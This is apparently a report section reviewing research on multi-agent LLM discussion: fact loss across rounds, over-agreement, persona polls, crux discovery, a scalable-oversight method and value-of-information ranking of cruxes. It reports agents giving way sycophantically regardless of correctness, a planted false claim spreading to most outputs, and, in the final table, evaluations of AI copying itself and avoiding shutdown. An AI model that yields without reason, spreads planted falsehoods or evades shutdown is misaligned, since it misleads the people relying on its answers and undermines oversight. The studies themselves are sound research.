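A discussion between agents should add claims to a map, because each agent can answer points that the others raise. But it can also remove claims, because agents condense what they read, leave out details and drift towards a common conclusion. A map drawn from their final messages will lack any claims or details lost earlier in the discussion.

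### Tracking facts from round to round

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured these losses with a method called DelibTrace.

1. GPT-5 splits the description of an issue into atomic facts, which are short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense alone. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue.
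2. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting stance, yes or no, on a question about the issue. Between them the agents have every fact, but no agent has them all.
3. The agents write an opening post containing their facts, then update it in three rounds of discussion. They read either everyone's posts or only those of their neighbours in a tree or chain.
4. After each round, GPT-5 identifies the facts and the stance in every agent's latest post.

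Call the facts that the agents started with *B* and the facts in their latest posts *P*. The retention of the whole system is the Jaccard index of the two sets, which is the number of facts in both divided by the number in either:

retention = |B ∩ P| / |B ∪ P|

GPT-5 looks only for facts from the original list, so *P* never contains anything outside *B*. The formula therefore gives the share of the original facts that at least one agent still mentions. If three of ten critical facts remain, retention is 0.3.

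Wan and colleagues also calculate the index for each agent separately, comparing its latest post with its own starting facts. This version is harder to interpret because the score falls when an agent learns new facts. If an agent starts with four facts, keeps them all and learns four more, it scores 4/8, the same as an agent that forgets two of its four and learns nothing.

The second formula, entropy, measures how divided the agents are. If *p* is the share of agents whose stance is yes, then:

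H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, six agents who split evenly have an entropy of 1, a five-to-one split gives 0.65, and unanimity gives 0.

The test used 710 ethical dilemmas from Reddit, on which human readers had disagreed, and 1,044 news stories likely to cause disagreement. The opening posts contained practically all the critical facts. This is what remained after three rounds, with ranges covering the three ways of connecting the agents:

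| Model | Critical facts retained, ethics | Critical facts retained, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35–0.47 | 0.27–0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77–0.78 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.77–0.78 | 0.70–0.72 |

Stances converged at the same time. With GPT-4.1, entropy fell in every round.

This happens partly because of the prompts. Agents are instructed to keep their known facts as far as possible, but after the opening post, each agent sees only its own previous post and the latest posts from others. Once a fact is missing from all of these posts, no agent can bring it back.

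Rewriting alone loses some facts too. On the news stories, when GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts three times without reading anyone else's, the share of critical facts they kept fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 points in a full discussion. GPT-4.1 also tends to write less than other models, averaging 87 words when asked to describe a news article, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. An agent that must answer several posts in one paragraph has to leave something out, so a missing fact isn't necessarily one that the agents considered and rejected.

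Concrete details were the most likely to be lost. Surviving facts averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale of abstractness, while lost facts averaged 2.33. In the car-closure debate, this would be like keeping the claim that shops in other cities kept their customers but losing the objection that those cities had better buses. Similarly, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found that when agents made up most of a group in a description game played by people and agents, the group's shared descriptions became more abstract and carried less information.

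GPT-5 judged that the facts that remained in Wan's discussions would give a misleading picture in 65% of the ethics cases and 58% of the news cases. These percentages depend on one model's judgment, and human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were critical. But a map that keeps the general claims and omits the exceptions would plausibly mislead people.

Two obvious remedies did little to reduce the loss of facts. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their stances from converging, but they lost facts at nearly the same rate. A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 60% of the critical facts on news stories, close to the average for groups that used only one of the three models.

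False claims could survive the discussion. When the researchers gave one GPT-4.1 agent a piece of misinformation, the false claim appeared in 59% of the final outputs, even though the other agents together had the facts to refute it.

### People lose information too

Wan and colleagues did not run the same test with people, but a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone already has than on facts only one member has.

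*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) compared people and agents on three tasks. As in the hiring experiment, a group could find the best option only by combining its members' private facts. After discussion, 39% of people's answers were correct, compared with 60% when people had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1 agents, the figures were 23% and 73%, so splitting up the facts reduced the agents' accuracy much more.

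Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, mostly from 2025, agents were right 30% of the time after discussion, compared with 81% when one agent had all the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67%, while GPT-5 Nano was no more accurate after discussion than before.

The two experiments show different failures. Li's agents often never mentioned their private facts, whereas Wan's agents stated everything at the start and then abandoned it. A system that fixes one failure could still have the other.

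### Agreement on a logic puzzle

Agents also agree more often than people do after a discussion. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used records of people discussing the Wason card task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on its back". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, but only 11% of participants chose it before the discussion.

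Shao recreated 100 of the groups with one agent for each person. Every agent received that person's initial answer and an instruction to defend it. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash in two modes, ordinary chat and step-by-step reasoning. Shao then counted how often all members of a group gave the same final answer:

| Comparison | People | Chat agents | Reasoning agents | Gap in percentage points |
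|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24% | 86% | 96% | 62 and 72 |
| The 45 groups in which every person posted | 51% | 85% | 96% | 34 and 44 |
| The 98 groups with enough submitted answers | 52% | 86% | 96% | 34 and 44 |

The first row exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the people never posted, and their old answers stayed on record, so one silent member could prevent a consensus. Agents almost always spoke, and they had to give a final answer. Shao chose the two adjusted comparisons after seeing the results, but they correct for real differences in how people and agents took part. The two comparisons give almost identical gaps.

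The agents' agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning groups still reached full consensus, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Another control measured how often agents agreed without influencing one another. Chat agents all gave the same answer in 31% of groups when they could not see one another's messages, and in 87% when they could. Reasoning agents agreed in 91% of groups without seeing any messages, so most of their consensus needed no discussion.

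### Do personas change their minds as citizens do?

A deliberative poll is a closer comparison for public policy than a logic puzzle is. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, including GPT-6-sol, they built 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six. In a second version, the same agents wrote the same number of turns without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side:

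| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | No such group |
| Six models, lowest to highest | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% | 28–49% |

The real panel's views hardly changed during its discussions. The agents' views shifted by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, although each correctly named the panel's real recommendation when asked directly. The agents' discussions were much more limited than the real event, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. That could explain why their results differed from the panel's, but not why agents reached similar views whether or not they had heard from each other.

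In another test, the agents read an argument against their own position, with different labels for its source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When it was attributed to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% changed sides.

Little of this was visible in the transcripts. In the team's earlier debates on other policy questions, agents answered one another and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave. Yet debates in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well on most measures of discussion quality. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to bring out arguments rather than to predict opinion. That seems a better use, though they had no record of real people's arguments to check the agents' reasons against.

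*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) made a similar comparison with America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters deliberated about policy. Wali and Tayyab gave balanced briefings to personas of these voters and asked them the survey questions before and after. Five of the questions measured hostility to the other party's supporters, for example by asking whether "those people" don't know enough.

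| | Average change in hostility, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Compared with the real voters |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 6.8 times as large |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 6.5 times as large |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 5 times as large |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Almost no change |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Opposite direction |

The voters also took part in group discussions and heard from experts, while the personas only read. In an exploratory test, adding responses from other agents made Gemini less realistic and GPT-5.1 somewhat more realistic. Gemini's shift grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift, while GPT-5.1's shift in the wrong direction shrank to 0.17 times the human shift.

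Even the large shifts may have had little to do with persuasion. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, over three times the change in the real voters. If a council showed personas its traffic plan and saw a similar shift, it could easily credit the plan when unrelated text might have had the same effect.

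### A jury that would not move

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite problem. Twelve agents played the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror who doubts the defendant's guilt gradually persuades the other eleven. Ersoz ran the simulation nine times with GPT-4o and nine times with Llama 4 Scout. In some runs the agents' personas included the film's opening votes, and in others the agents chose their own.

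Seventeen of the 18 juries failed to reach a unanimous verdict. The other, a Llama jury without assigned votes, acquitted. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, even when instructed to weigh the evidence fairly and not cling to first instincts. The same instruction raised Llama's average from two vote changes per run to six.

The averages are rough because each combination of model and instructions was run three times. A film is also an odd standard to measure against, because a screenwriter decided that the dissenter would win. Ersoz had no human jury for comparison, and real jurors who started eleven to one for conviction might well not acquit either.

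### Can agents agree too much and persuade too little?

The jury result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. Many of these juries began split eleven to one. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, so most of them would still have agreed with each other at the end, but a run counted as a failure unless all twelve agreed. Shao's groups had about four members on average, so unanimity was much easier to reach.

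Agents can also agree without persuading each other, because copies of one model tend to favour the same answer. Shao's reasoning agents agreed without seeing any messages, and Jang's agents reached much the same result alone. In 59% to 76% of cases in Wan's experiments, the majority answer after discussion matched the one the model gave when asked directly. A coin toss would match half the time, so the model's own view influences the outcome but falls well short of determining it.

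The prompt affects whether an agent gives in to that pull, so the same model can look stubborn or easily led. In Jang's debates, about half the agents changed sides when nothing reminded them of their starting position, and far fewer did when the prompt restated it in one line. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% when it could not. It also gave too much weight to opposing advice.

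Reminders don't always work, however. In Shao's puzzle, an instruction to defend the starting answer reduced consensus among chat agents from 99% to 82%, but repeating that answer at every turn did not reduce it further. A model may abandon an assigned answer to a puzzle more readily than an assigned political position because it can work out its own solution to the puzzle.

The type of question may affect how much agents over-agree, but the evidence is mixed. When Shao repeated the exercise with 20 students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents converged less than the students. *DEBATE* (2025), which also covers matters of opinion, found that agents converged more than people did, using a sample of 2,788 people in groups of four. The larger study deserves more weight, so over-agreement probably isn't confined to questions with a right answer.

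Agents may also be too agreeable. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. But in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), encouraging agents to prefer correctness to agreement did not make them abandon right answers for wrong ones any less often.

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training from human feedback. The choice of model clearly matters, but this cause is hard to establish by comparing two models that differ in many other ways.

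Most of these results may have the same explanation, which is that agents move towards the answer their model favours unless the prompt holds them to a position, and that in some models reading what other agents write makes this happen faster. This would explain why some groups agree without exchanging reasons and why some jurors hear every reason without changing their minds. It is still a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied the task, the prompt and the model together.

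### Recording what the discussion drops

A system that saves the agents' opening arguments can map the disagreement twice, once from those arguments and again after the discussion. Any claim that appears only in the first map should be added to the second, with the rebuttal attached if another agent rebutted it, or unchanged if the agents just stopped mentioning it. The second map still matters because it contains replies that agents could make only after reading one another's arguments.

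Comparing the two versions would also catch some false agreement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 2,677 records of agent conversations in which the group's decision process was flawed. In 1,913 of them the agents settled too early, and in 153 their apparent agreement hid an unresolved conflict.

Agents could also keep the facts in view throughout. Wan and colleagues propose a shared evidence ledger, a list that exists outside the conversation so that a fact doesn't depend on someone repeating it. They have not tested it, but Li's experiments suggest that changing the procedure can help a great deal. On 18 of the tasks with private facts, accuracy changed as follows:

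| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Agents share facts and objections, then decide | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts first | 93% | 98% |

In the third procedure, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. When agents are used to map a disagreement, the designer already knows what information each one received, so disclosing all of it takes little effort.

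Assigning an agent to disagree is less dependable. In four-agent groups on a smaller set of tasks, one dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

Designers who report that agents changed their minds should also run the same agents without letting them read each other's messages. If the agents reach the same final positions in both runs, the change is not evidence that any argument was persuasive. A council also should not treat a count of agents' final positions as a forecast of what residents would accept. It can ask residents directly and show them the arguments from both versions of the map.

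## How can AI agents find cruxes?

A map that keeps every argument from before and after a discussion can hold dozens of claims, and the council needs to know which few its decision depends on. Agents can look for them in three ways, listed here from least to most computing:

- Ask a model what the cruxes will be before it reasons about the question. These are predicted cruxes.
- Run the model once and pick out the assumptions its answer rests on.
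- Run the model many times and collect the points on which the finished rollouts differ. These are discovered cruxes.

If predicted cruxes were reliable, they would be the most useful kind, because they tell people what to find out before deciding. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the two cheaper methods find the same cruxes as the third.

They define a crux as a question that a model answers differently across rollouts and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Suppose a model forecasts many times whether Frontier Airlines will go bankrupt, and assumes every time that the airline has enough cash. Whether the airline has enough cash is then not a crux for the model, even if the airline's survival depends on it.

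### Comparing rollouts in pairs

The first test covered 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4-mini wrote three scouting reports on each team, one as a traditional analyst, one as a statistician and one as a specialist in matchups. GPT-5.4-nano then forecast each game nine times, once for each pairing of one team's report with the other's. The same model predicted the cruxes given all six reports, so it had all the information the rollouts would use.

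The second test used 15 events from the public forecasting site Metaculus, including the Frontier bankruptcy. GPT-5-nano produced 29 or 30 rollouts per event, each with its own web searches. The larger GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the question's text alone.

The prediction prompts varied a good deal, so the wording of any one prompt is unlikely to explain a poor result. One basketball prompt asked for at least 12 points of disagreement. One Metaculus prompt asked the model to imagine the answers that many copies of itself would give, and another asked it to script a debate between two forecasters.

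To find the discovered cruxes, a model reads two rollouts side by side. In the basketball version it lists the factual claims, reasoning steps, unstated assumptions and intermediate conclusions of each, then turns every difference into a yes-or-no question. The question has to meet four conditions:

- Its two answers exclude each other.
- It comes before the conclusion and does not restate it.
- Both answers are claims about the world, not about what a forecast assumes.
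- It is specific and clear.

The question "Is inflation sticky in the relevant period?" passes, but "Does the analyst's model assume inflation is sticky?" fails. The second condition rules out cruxes that restate the whole debate. The prompt in *Finding cruxes in T3C* allowed them.

The model compares every pair of rollouts, even when both back the same team, because their reasons may conflict. Nine rollouts make 36 pairs, which produced about 160 cruxes per game, many of them paraphrases. Grouping the paraphrases left about 28 distinct cruxes in a typical game. Five of the nine rollouts found 61% of these and seven found 83%, so further rollouts would probably have added more. On Metaculus, the number of distinct cruxes levelled off at about five per event.

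Comparing the 36 pairs cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents per game. Predicting the cruxes cost about 1 cent, and reading them from one finished rollout cost about a tenth of a cent. These figures exclude the cost of the rollouts, but a council could easily afford any of the three methods.

### Why the comparison needs a shuffled baseline

Two lists of cruxes rarely use the same words, so Reber and colleagues needed a rule for when two cruxes count as the same. In the main test, two cruxes match if settling one would necessarily settle the other. A reranker, a model that scores how well one text matches another, scored each pair of cruxes in both orders. Software then put each crux in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups. It chose the grouping that stayed the same over the widest range of distances.

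For each game or event, the researchers drew 25 predicted and 25 discovered cruxes and clustered all 50 together. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain both kinds.

On its own this number is misleading, because a crux that matches nothing forms a cluster of one, which can never contain both kinds. Suppose there are only three predicted and three discovered cruxes, and the software might cluster them in either of these ways:

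| Cluster sizes | Clusters with both kinds | Overlap | Average overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The pair | 1 of 5 (20%) | 12% |
| 4, 2 | The cluster of four | 1 of 2 (50%) | 80% |

The second overlap is higher but less impressive. A cluster of four must contain both kinds, since there are only three of each, so the whole of that overlap was guaranteed. The last column corrects for this. It keeps the clusters as they are, deals out the labels "predicted" and "discovered" again at random, and averages the overlap over many shuffles. If *n* of *N* cruxes are predicted, a cluster of size *c* contains both kinds with probability

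p = 1 − [C(N − n, c) + C(n, c)] / C(N, c)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For the pair in the example, p = 1 − (3 + 3)/15 = 0.6. The baseline is the average of *p* over all the clusters, which gives 0.6/5 = 12% in the first row and (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% in the second.

### Can a model predict its own cruxes?

| Forecasts | Cruxes compared with the discovered ones | Overlap | Baseline | Below their own baseline |
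|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Predicted | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 games |
| Metaculus | Predicted | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 events |
| Basketball | From one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 47 of 59 games |
| Metaculus | From one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% | 2 of 15 events |

Reber and colleagues describe the predicted cruxes as doing "worse than a random shuffle". A shuffle moves discovered cruxes into the predicted list, so the baseline measures how much the two lists would overlap if both came from the same source. An overlap far below this baseline means that the lists cover different things, not that random guesses would have done better.

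In the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One discovered crux concerned how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. For Frontier, both lists included cash, debts and demand for air travel, but the bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines, came up only in the rollouts.

A simpler measure is the share of discovered cruxes that had at least one predicted crux in the same cluster. This was 23% in basketball and 75% on Metaculus, but the Metaculus clusters were broad, so being in the same cluster is weak evidence that two cruxes match. Even so, asking for cruxes in advance seems a reasonable way to find the main topics of a disagreement, though not the particular points on which rollouts will split.

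A single rollout did better. For fairness, the comparison excluded any discovered crux that came from a pair containing that rollout. On Metaculus, the remaining discovered cruxes overlapped with the single rollout's cruxes about as much as two random samples from the same source would. In basketball, the overlap was slightly below that level, and the rollout's dozen or so cruxes matched only 29% of the discovered ones. A single rollout therefore produces roughly the right kind of crux but can miss most of them.

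Pairwise comparison may matter less than having many rollouts. When the researchers extracted cruxes from each basketball rollout separately and pooled the lists, the overlap was 28.2%, compared with a baseline of 30.8%. A council could save money this way, but it would lose the record of which rollouts took which side.

The gap between predicted and discovered cruxes survived many attempts to explain it away:

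- **Matching rule.** Stricter and looser definitions of "the same crux" left gaps of 26 to 36 points.
- **Vague wording.** In basketball, 91% of discovered cruxes stated a specific value, compared with 32% of predicted ones. Asking for specific predictions raised their share to 97% and cut the gap from 25 points to 16. However, the overlap stayed at about 17%, and only the baseline fell.
- **One-sided games.** In the 29 games where the rollouts disagreed about the winner, the overlap was 16.0% against a baseline of 40.5%.
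- **Choice of model.** The gap also appeared with Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Models predicted the cruxes of their own forecasts at most marginally better than those of another model's.
- **Scattered targets.** Two random halves of the discovered cruxes overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and discovered lists did, so the discovered cruxes were not too varied to match.

### Are the discovered cruxes really cruxes?

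These checks make it fairly certain that the two lists differ. They do not show that the discovered list is better, because nobody changed an assumption and reran the forecast to see whether it moved. Few forecasts would plausibly depend on whether Iowa State forced exactly 23 turnovers in one earlier game.

Some of the basketball cruxes may also come from the design of the test. The rollouts read different scouting reports, which sometimes contradicted each other. Two gave Iowa State's record as 27–7 and the third as 26–6, so rollouts can disagree about a fact that anyone could look up. Contradictory scouting reports cannot explain the Metaculus result, but in that test the predicting model lacked the search results that the rollouts had used.

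The scoring counts every crux equally, so missing a trivial one lowers the score as much as missing the one that decides the forecast. Weighting cruxes by their value of information might shrink the gap or widen it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) takes this approach, scoring each crux a model names by how much resolving it moves a prediction market.

The matching is another weak point. Reber and colleagues chose the reranker's instructions by how well its judgments agreed with a language model's, rather than people's, on 2,000 pairs of cruxes. The language model labelled only 34 pairs as matches, and only three of those joined a predicted crux to a discovered one. Three is too few to measure how well the reranker recognises such matches, which determine the overlap.

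Most of the models were small, and a discovered crux can reflect a small model's mistake. In one rollout about Frontier Airlines, written on 1 March 2026, the model cited as evidence that the airline had not filed for bankruptcy by 1 May, which was still two months away. Such errors are useful to someone checking the model, but they don't belong on a public map of a disagreement. Larger models may make fewer of them and predict their own cruxes better.

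Finally, all the questions were forecasts, whereas the car closure is a decision. A designer could ask each rollout to recommend or reject the closure and then compare the reasons. The designer would also need to change the extraction prompt, which is limited to objective claims about the world. Otherwise, a disagreement over whether health matters more than drivers' convenience would be left out, even though it may be the crux.

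### Letting agents use a crux to change sides

Comparing finished rollouts does not resolve the disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two agents try to resolve their disagreement using an idea from *Double Crux*. The method is meant to help a judge supervise models that know more than the judge does. The usual proposal is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and the judge picks one. In Disagreement Resolution, the agents share the goal of finding the right answer and may switch answers.

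1. Two agents answer a question independently. The exchange goes ahead only if their answers differ.
2. Each agent reads the other's answer and reasoning and looks for the crux, which may be a disputed premise, a step of inference or a subquestion.
3. Each updates its confidence, then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes out its reasoning again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the answers match or five turns have passed.
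6. The judge reads the result and gives a final answer.

Step 2 is looser in practice than in theory. The prompt asks each agent to identify "every concrete conflict" and say which side has the stronger argument, but it doesn't ask which one conflict would change the answer.

One published exchange shows how a crux can work. The puzzle was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to name the correct intermediate result. GPT-4o chose 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7. Each persuaded the other in the first turn, so they swapped answers, and they swapped back in the second. In the third, Claude pointed out that GPT-4o's solution, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the four numbers. GPT-4o switched to 3/7 in the same turn, and the judge accepted the correct solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7.

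An exchange can end with both agents right ("truth-consensus"), with both wrong (an "agreement trap"), or with the agents still divided after five turns ("disagreement collapse"). In a debate, the agents cannot change positions, so they always end divided.

The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. On each question, one model in a pair was right and the other was wrong. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, acted as judges.

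| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both agents | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |

The 13-point lead over debate is less impressive than it looks. Choosing between the two agents' answers at random would score 50%, so debate didn't help these judges choose. Always taking the stronger agent's first answer would score 64.6%, although someone would have to know which agent was stronger. The result also depends on the pair of agents. Disagreement Resolution scored higher than separate arguments with GLM and Kimi (67.6% to 54.6%), but lower with GPT-4o and Claude (56.5% to 59.3%).

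The judge had little influence on the outcome. The agents agreed in at least 96% of exchanges, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the judges' errors must therefore have been agreement traps. With stronger judges and the GPT-4o and Claude pair, debate did slightly better than Disagreement Resolution.

If the agents were switching because of good arguments, they should give up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. The frequencies that Jiang and colleagues published imply the following rates:

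| Agent | Switched when its answer was right | Switched when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

Only Kimi's responses depended much on whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o gave way almost every time in both cases, so listing the conflicts did not ensure that it gave way for a good reason.

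If the agents agreed about the car closure, nobody could tell whether they had found the right answer or had just given in to each other, because there is no known correct answer to check against. The council would do better to keep the list of conflicts from every turn and ignore which side the agents end up on. Each conflict is a candidate crux, even if one agent concedes too easily.

### Are a model's cruxes the same as people's?

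A discovered crux shows where a model is uncertain, which may not be where people disagree. Suppose the model assumes in every rollout on the car closure that shops will keep their customers. The method would find no crux there, even though this is what divides the resident and the shopkeeper. The rollouts might also differ on a claim that neither person doubts. Giving the agents personas would bring back the shopkeeper's claim, but the cruxes would then be those of a shopkeeper the model imagines.

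Models are also poor at judging what changes a particular person's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people explain a view, invite objections and mark any reply that changes their mind. The study collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that changed the poster's mind and one that did not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply separately.

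The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with the posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed considerably more with each other, so asking several models would not reveal the problem. Replies that brought in new material persuaded people more often, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. If the same bias affects the search for cruxes, models will tend to miss considerations that a person has not yet mentioned.

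The test was hard, since a post contains only part of what its writer thinks, and a poster may not have marked every reply that had some effect. It also used whole replies instead of single claims. But finding someone's crux mostly requires recognising what would change their mind, and the models did no better on factual topics than on questions of value.

The alternative is to let a model propose possible cruxes and have people decide. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for disagreements that went unnoticed in a meeting. In its example, a manager tells an engineer to learn "Torch", meaning an old version of the software, and the engineer agrees but studies the new one. A model reads the transcript and writes multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers alone. If two people choose different answers, they may have a disagreement that neither had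 noticed, and they then confirm whether it is real.

Across 18 real meetings with 43 participants, a small model trained for the task found an average of 2.9 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they had not voiced. Liu and colleagues also ran a separate test on invented dialogues with simulated participants. GPT-5.4 scored 32 out of 100 when it was simply asked to list the hidden disagreements, and 50 when it asked participants questions instead. The score combines how many disagreements the model found with how many of its suggestions were real. A score of 50 would be poor if the model had the final say, but here participants judge its suggestions, and a bad question takes up only the time needed to answer it.

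Different answers reveal a disagreement, not a crux. To check a model's cruxes with the people concerned, the council could go further:

1. Ask residents for their own reasons before showing them any candidates, so that the list cannot put ideas in their heads.
2. Have each resident answer the candidate questions alone.
3. For each question, ask whether the opposite answer would change their mind about the closure, and note any double cruxes.
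4. Compare the candidates with the reasons from step 1, to see which cruxes the model missed.
5. Give some residents, chosen at random, good evidence on a claim they called a crux, and give the others evidence on a claim they said would not move them. If people know their own cruxes, opinion on the closure should shift more in the first group.

None of these studies has done this. Steps 1 to 4 need little more than a questionnaire. Step 5 matters because people can be wrong about what would change their minds, but it works only for factual cruxes. For a crux about values, the council has to rely on what people say.

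## How can the value of a crux be measured?

A questionnaire could produce a dozen claims that residents call cruxes. Investigating each one takes time and money, so the council needs to know which answers would change people's views most. One way to estimate this is value of information, which measures how much learning the answer to one question would, on average, reduce someone's uncertainty about another.

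### How much uncertainty would an answer remove?

Suppose the council is considering a trial closure to find out whether a permanent one would cause a lasting fall in shop sales. Let *p* be the probability that a person assigns to a lasting fall. The person's uncertainty is H(p), the entropy that Wan and colleagues used to measure how divided their agents were. H(p) is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and it ranges from 0 for someone who is certain to 1 for someone who says 0.5.

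The trial will either show a fall in sales or not. Let *q* be the probability that the person gives to a fall during the trial. If the trial shows one, the person's probability of a lasting fall becomes p₁, and if it doesn't, p₀. The value of information is then:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

The first term is the person's current uncertainty. The other two give the uncertainty that would remain after each result, weighted by how likely the person thinks that result is.

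Ana, a resident, gives 0.3 to a lasting fall. Ana thinks the trial has an even chance of showing a fall, and would then say 0.5, or otherwise 0.1. The three entropies are H(0.3) = 0.881, H(0.5) = 1 and H(0.1) = 0.469, so the value of the trial to Ana is:

0.881 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.469 ≈ 0.147 bits

Complete certainty about the shops would remove all 0.881 bits, so the trial provides about 17% of the most that Ana could learn.

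Ben, a shopkeeper, puts the probability of a lasting fall at 0.8, and no trial result would change that, perhaps because a few months of sales prove little about the next ten years. Since the trial wouldn't reduce Ben's uncertainty, it is worth nothing to him and can't be a double crux. The council might still run it for people like Ana, but it shouldn't expect the result to settle her argument with Ben.

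A questionnaire needs only three of the four numbers, because a consistent person's estimate today is the weighted average of the two possible later ones: p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀. Ana's answers are consistent, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. If she had said 0.7 after a fall, that term alone would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is more than her total of 0.3, and the council would have to ask her again.

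### What would narrow a disagreement about AI?

The formula is decades old, but the Forecasting Research Institute was the first to use it to rank cruxes. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change either side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 22 participants spent eight weeks on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100.

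Eleven participants were concerned about this risk. The other 11 were sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Even this small change was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

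The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which events would settle by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into precise questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the median value of some of these questions, as a percentage of the most that each person could learn:

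| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
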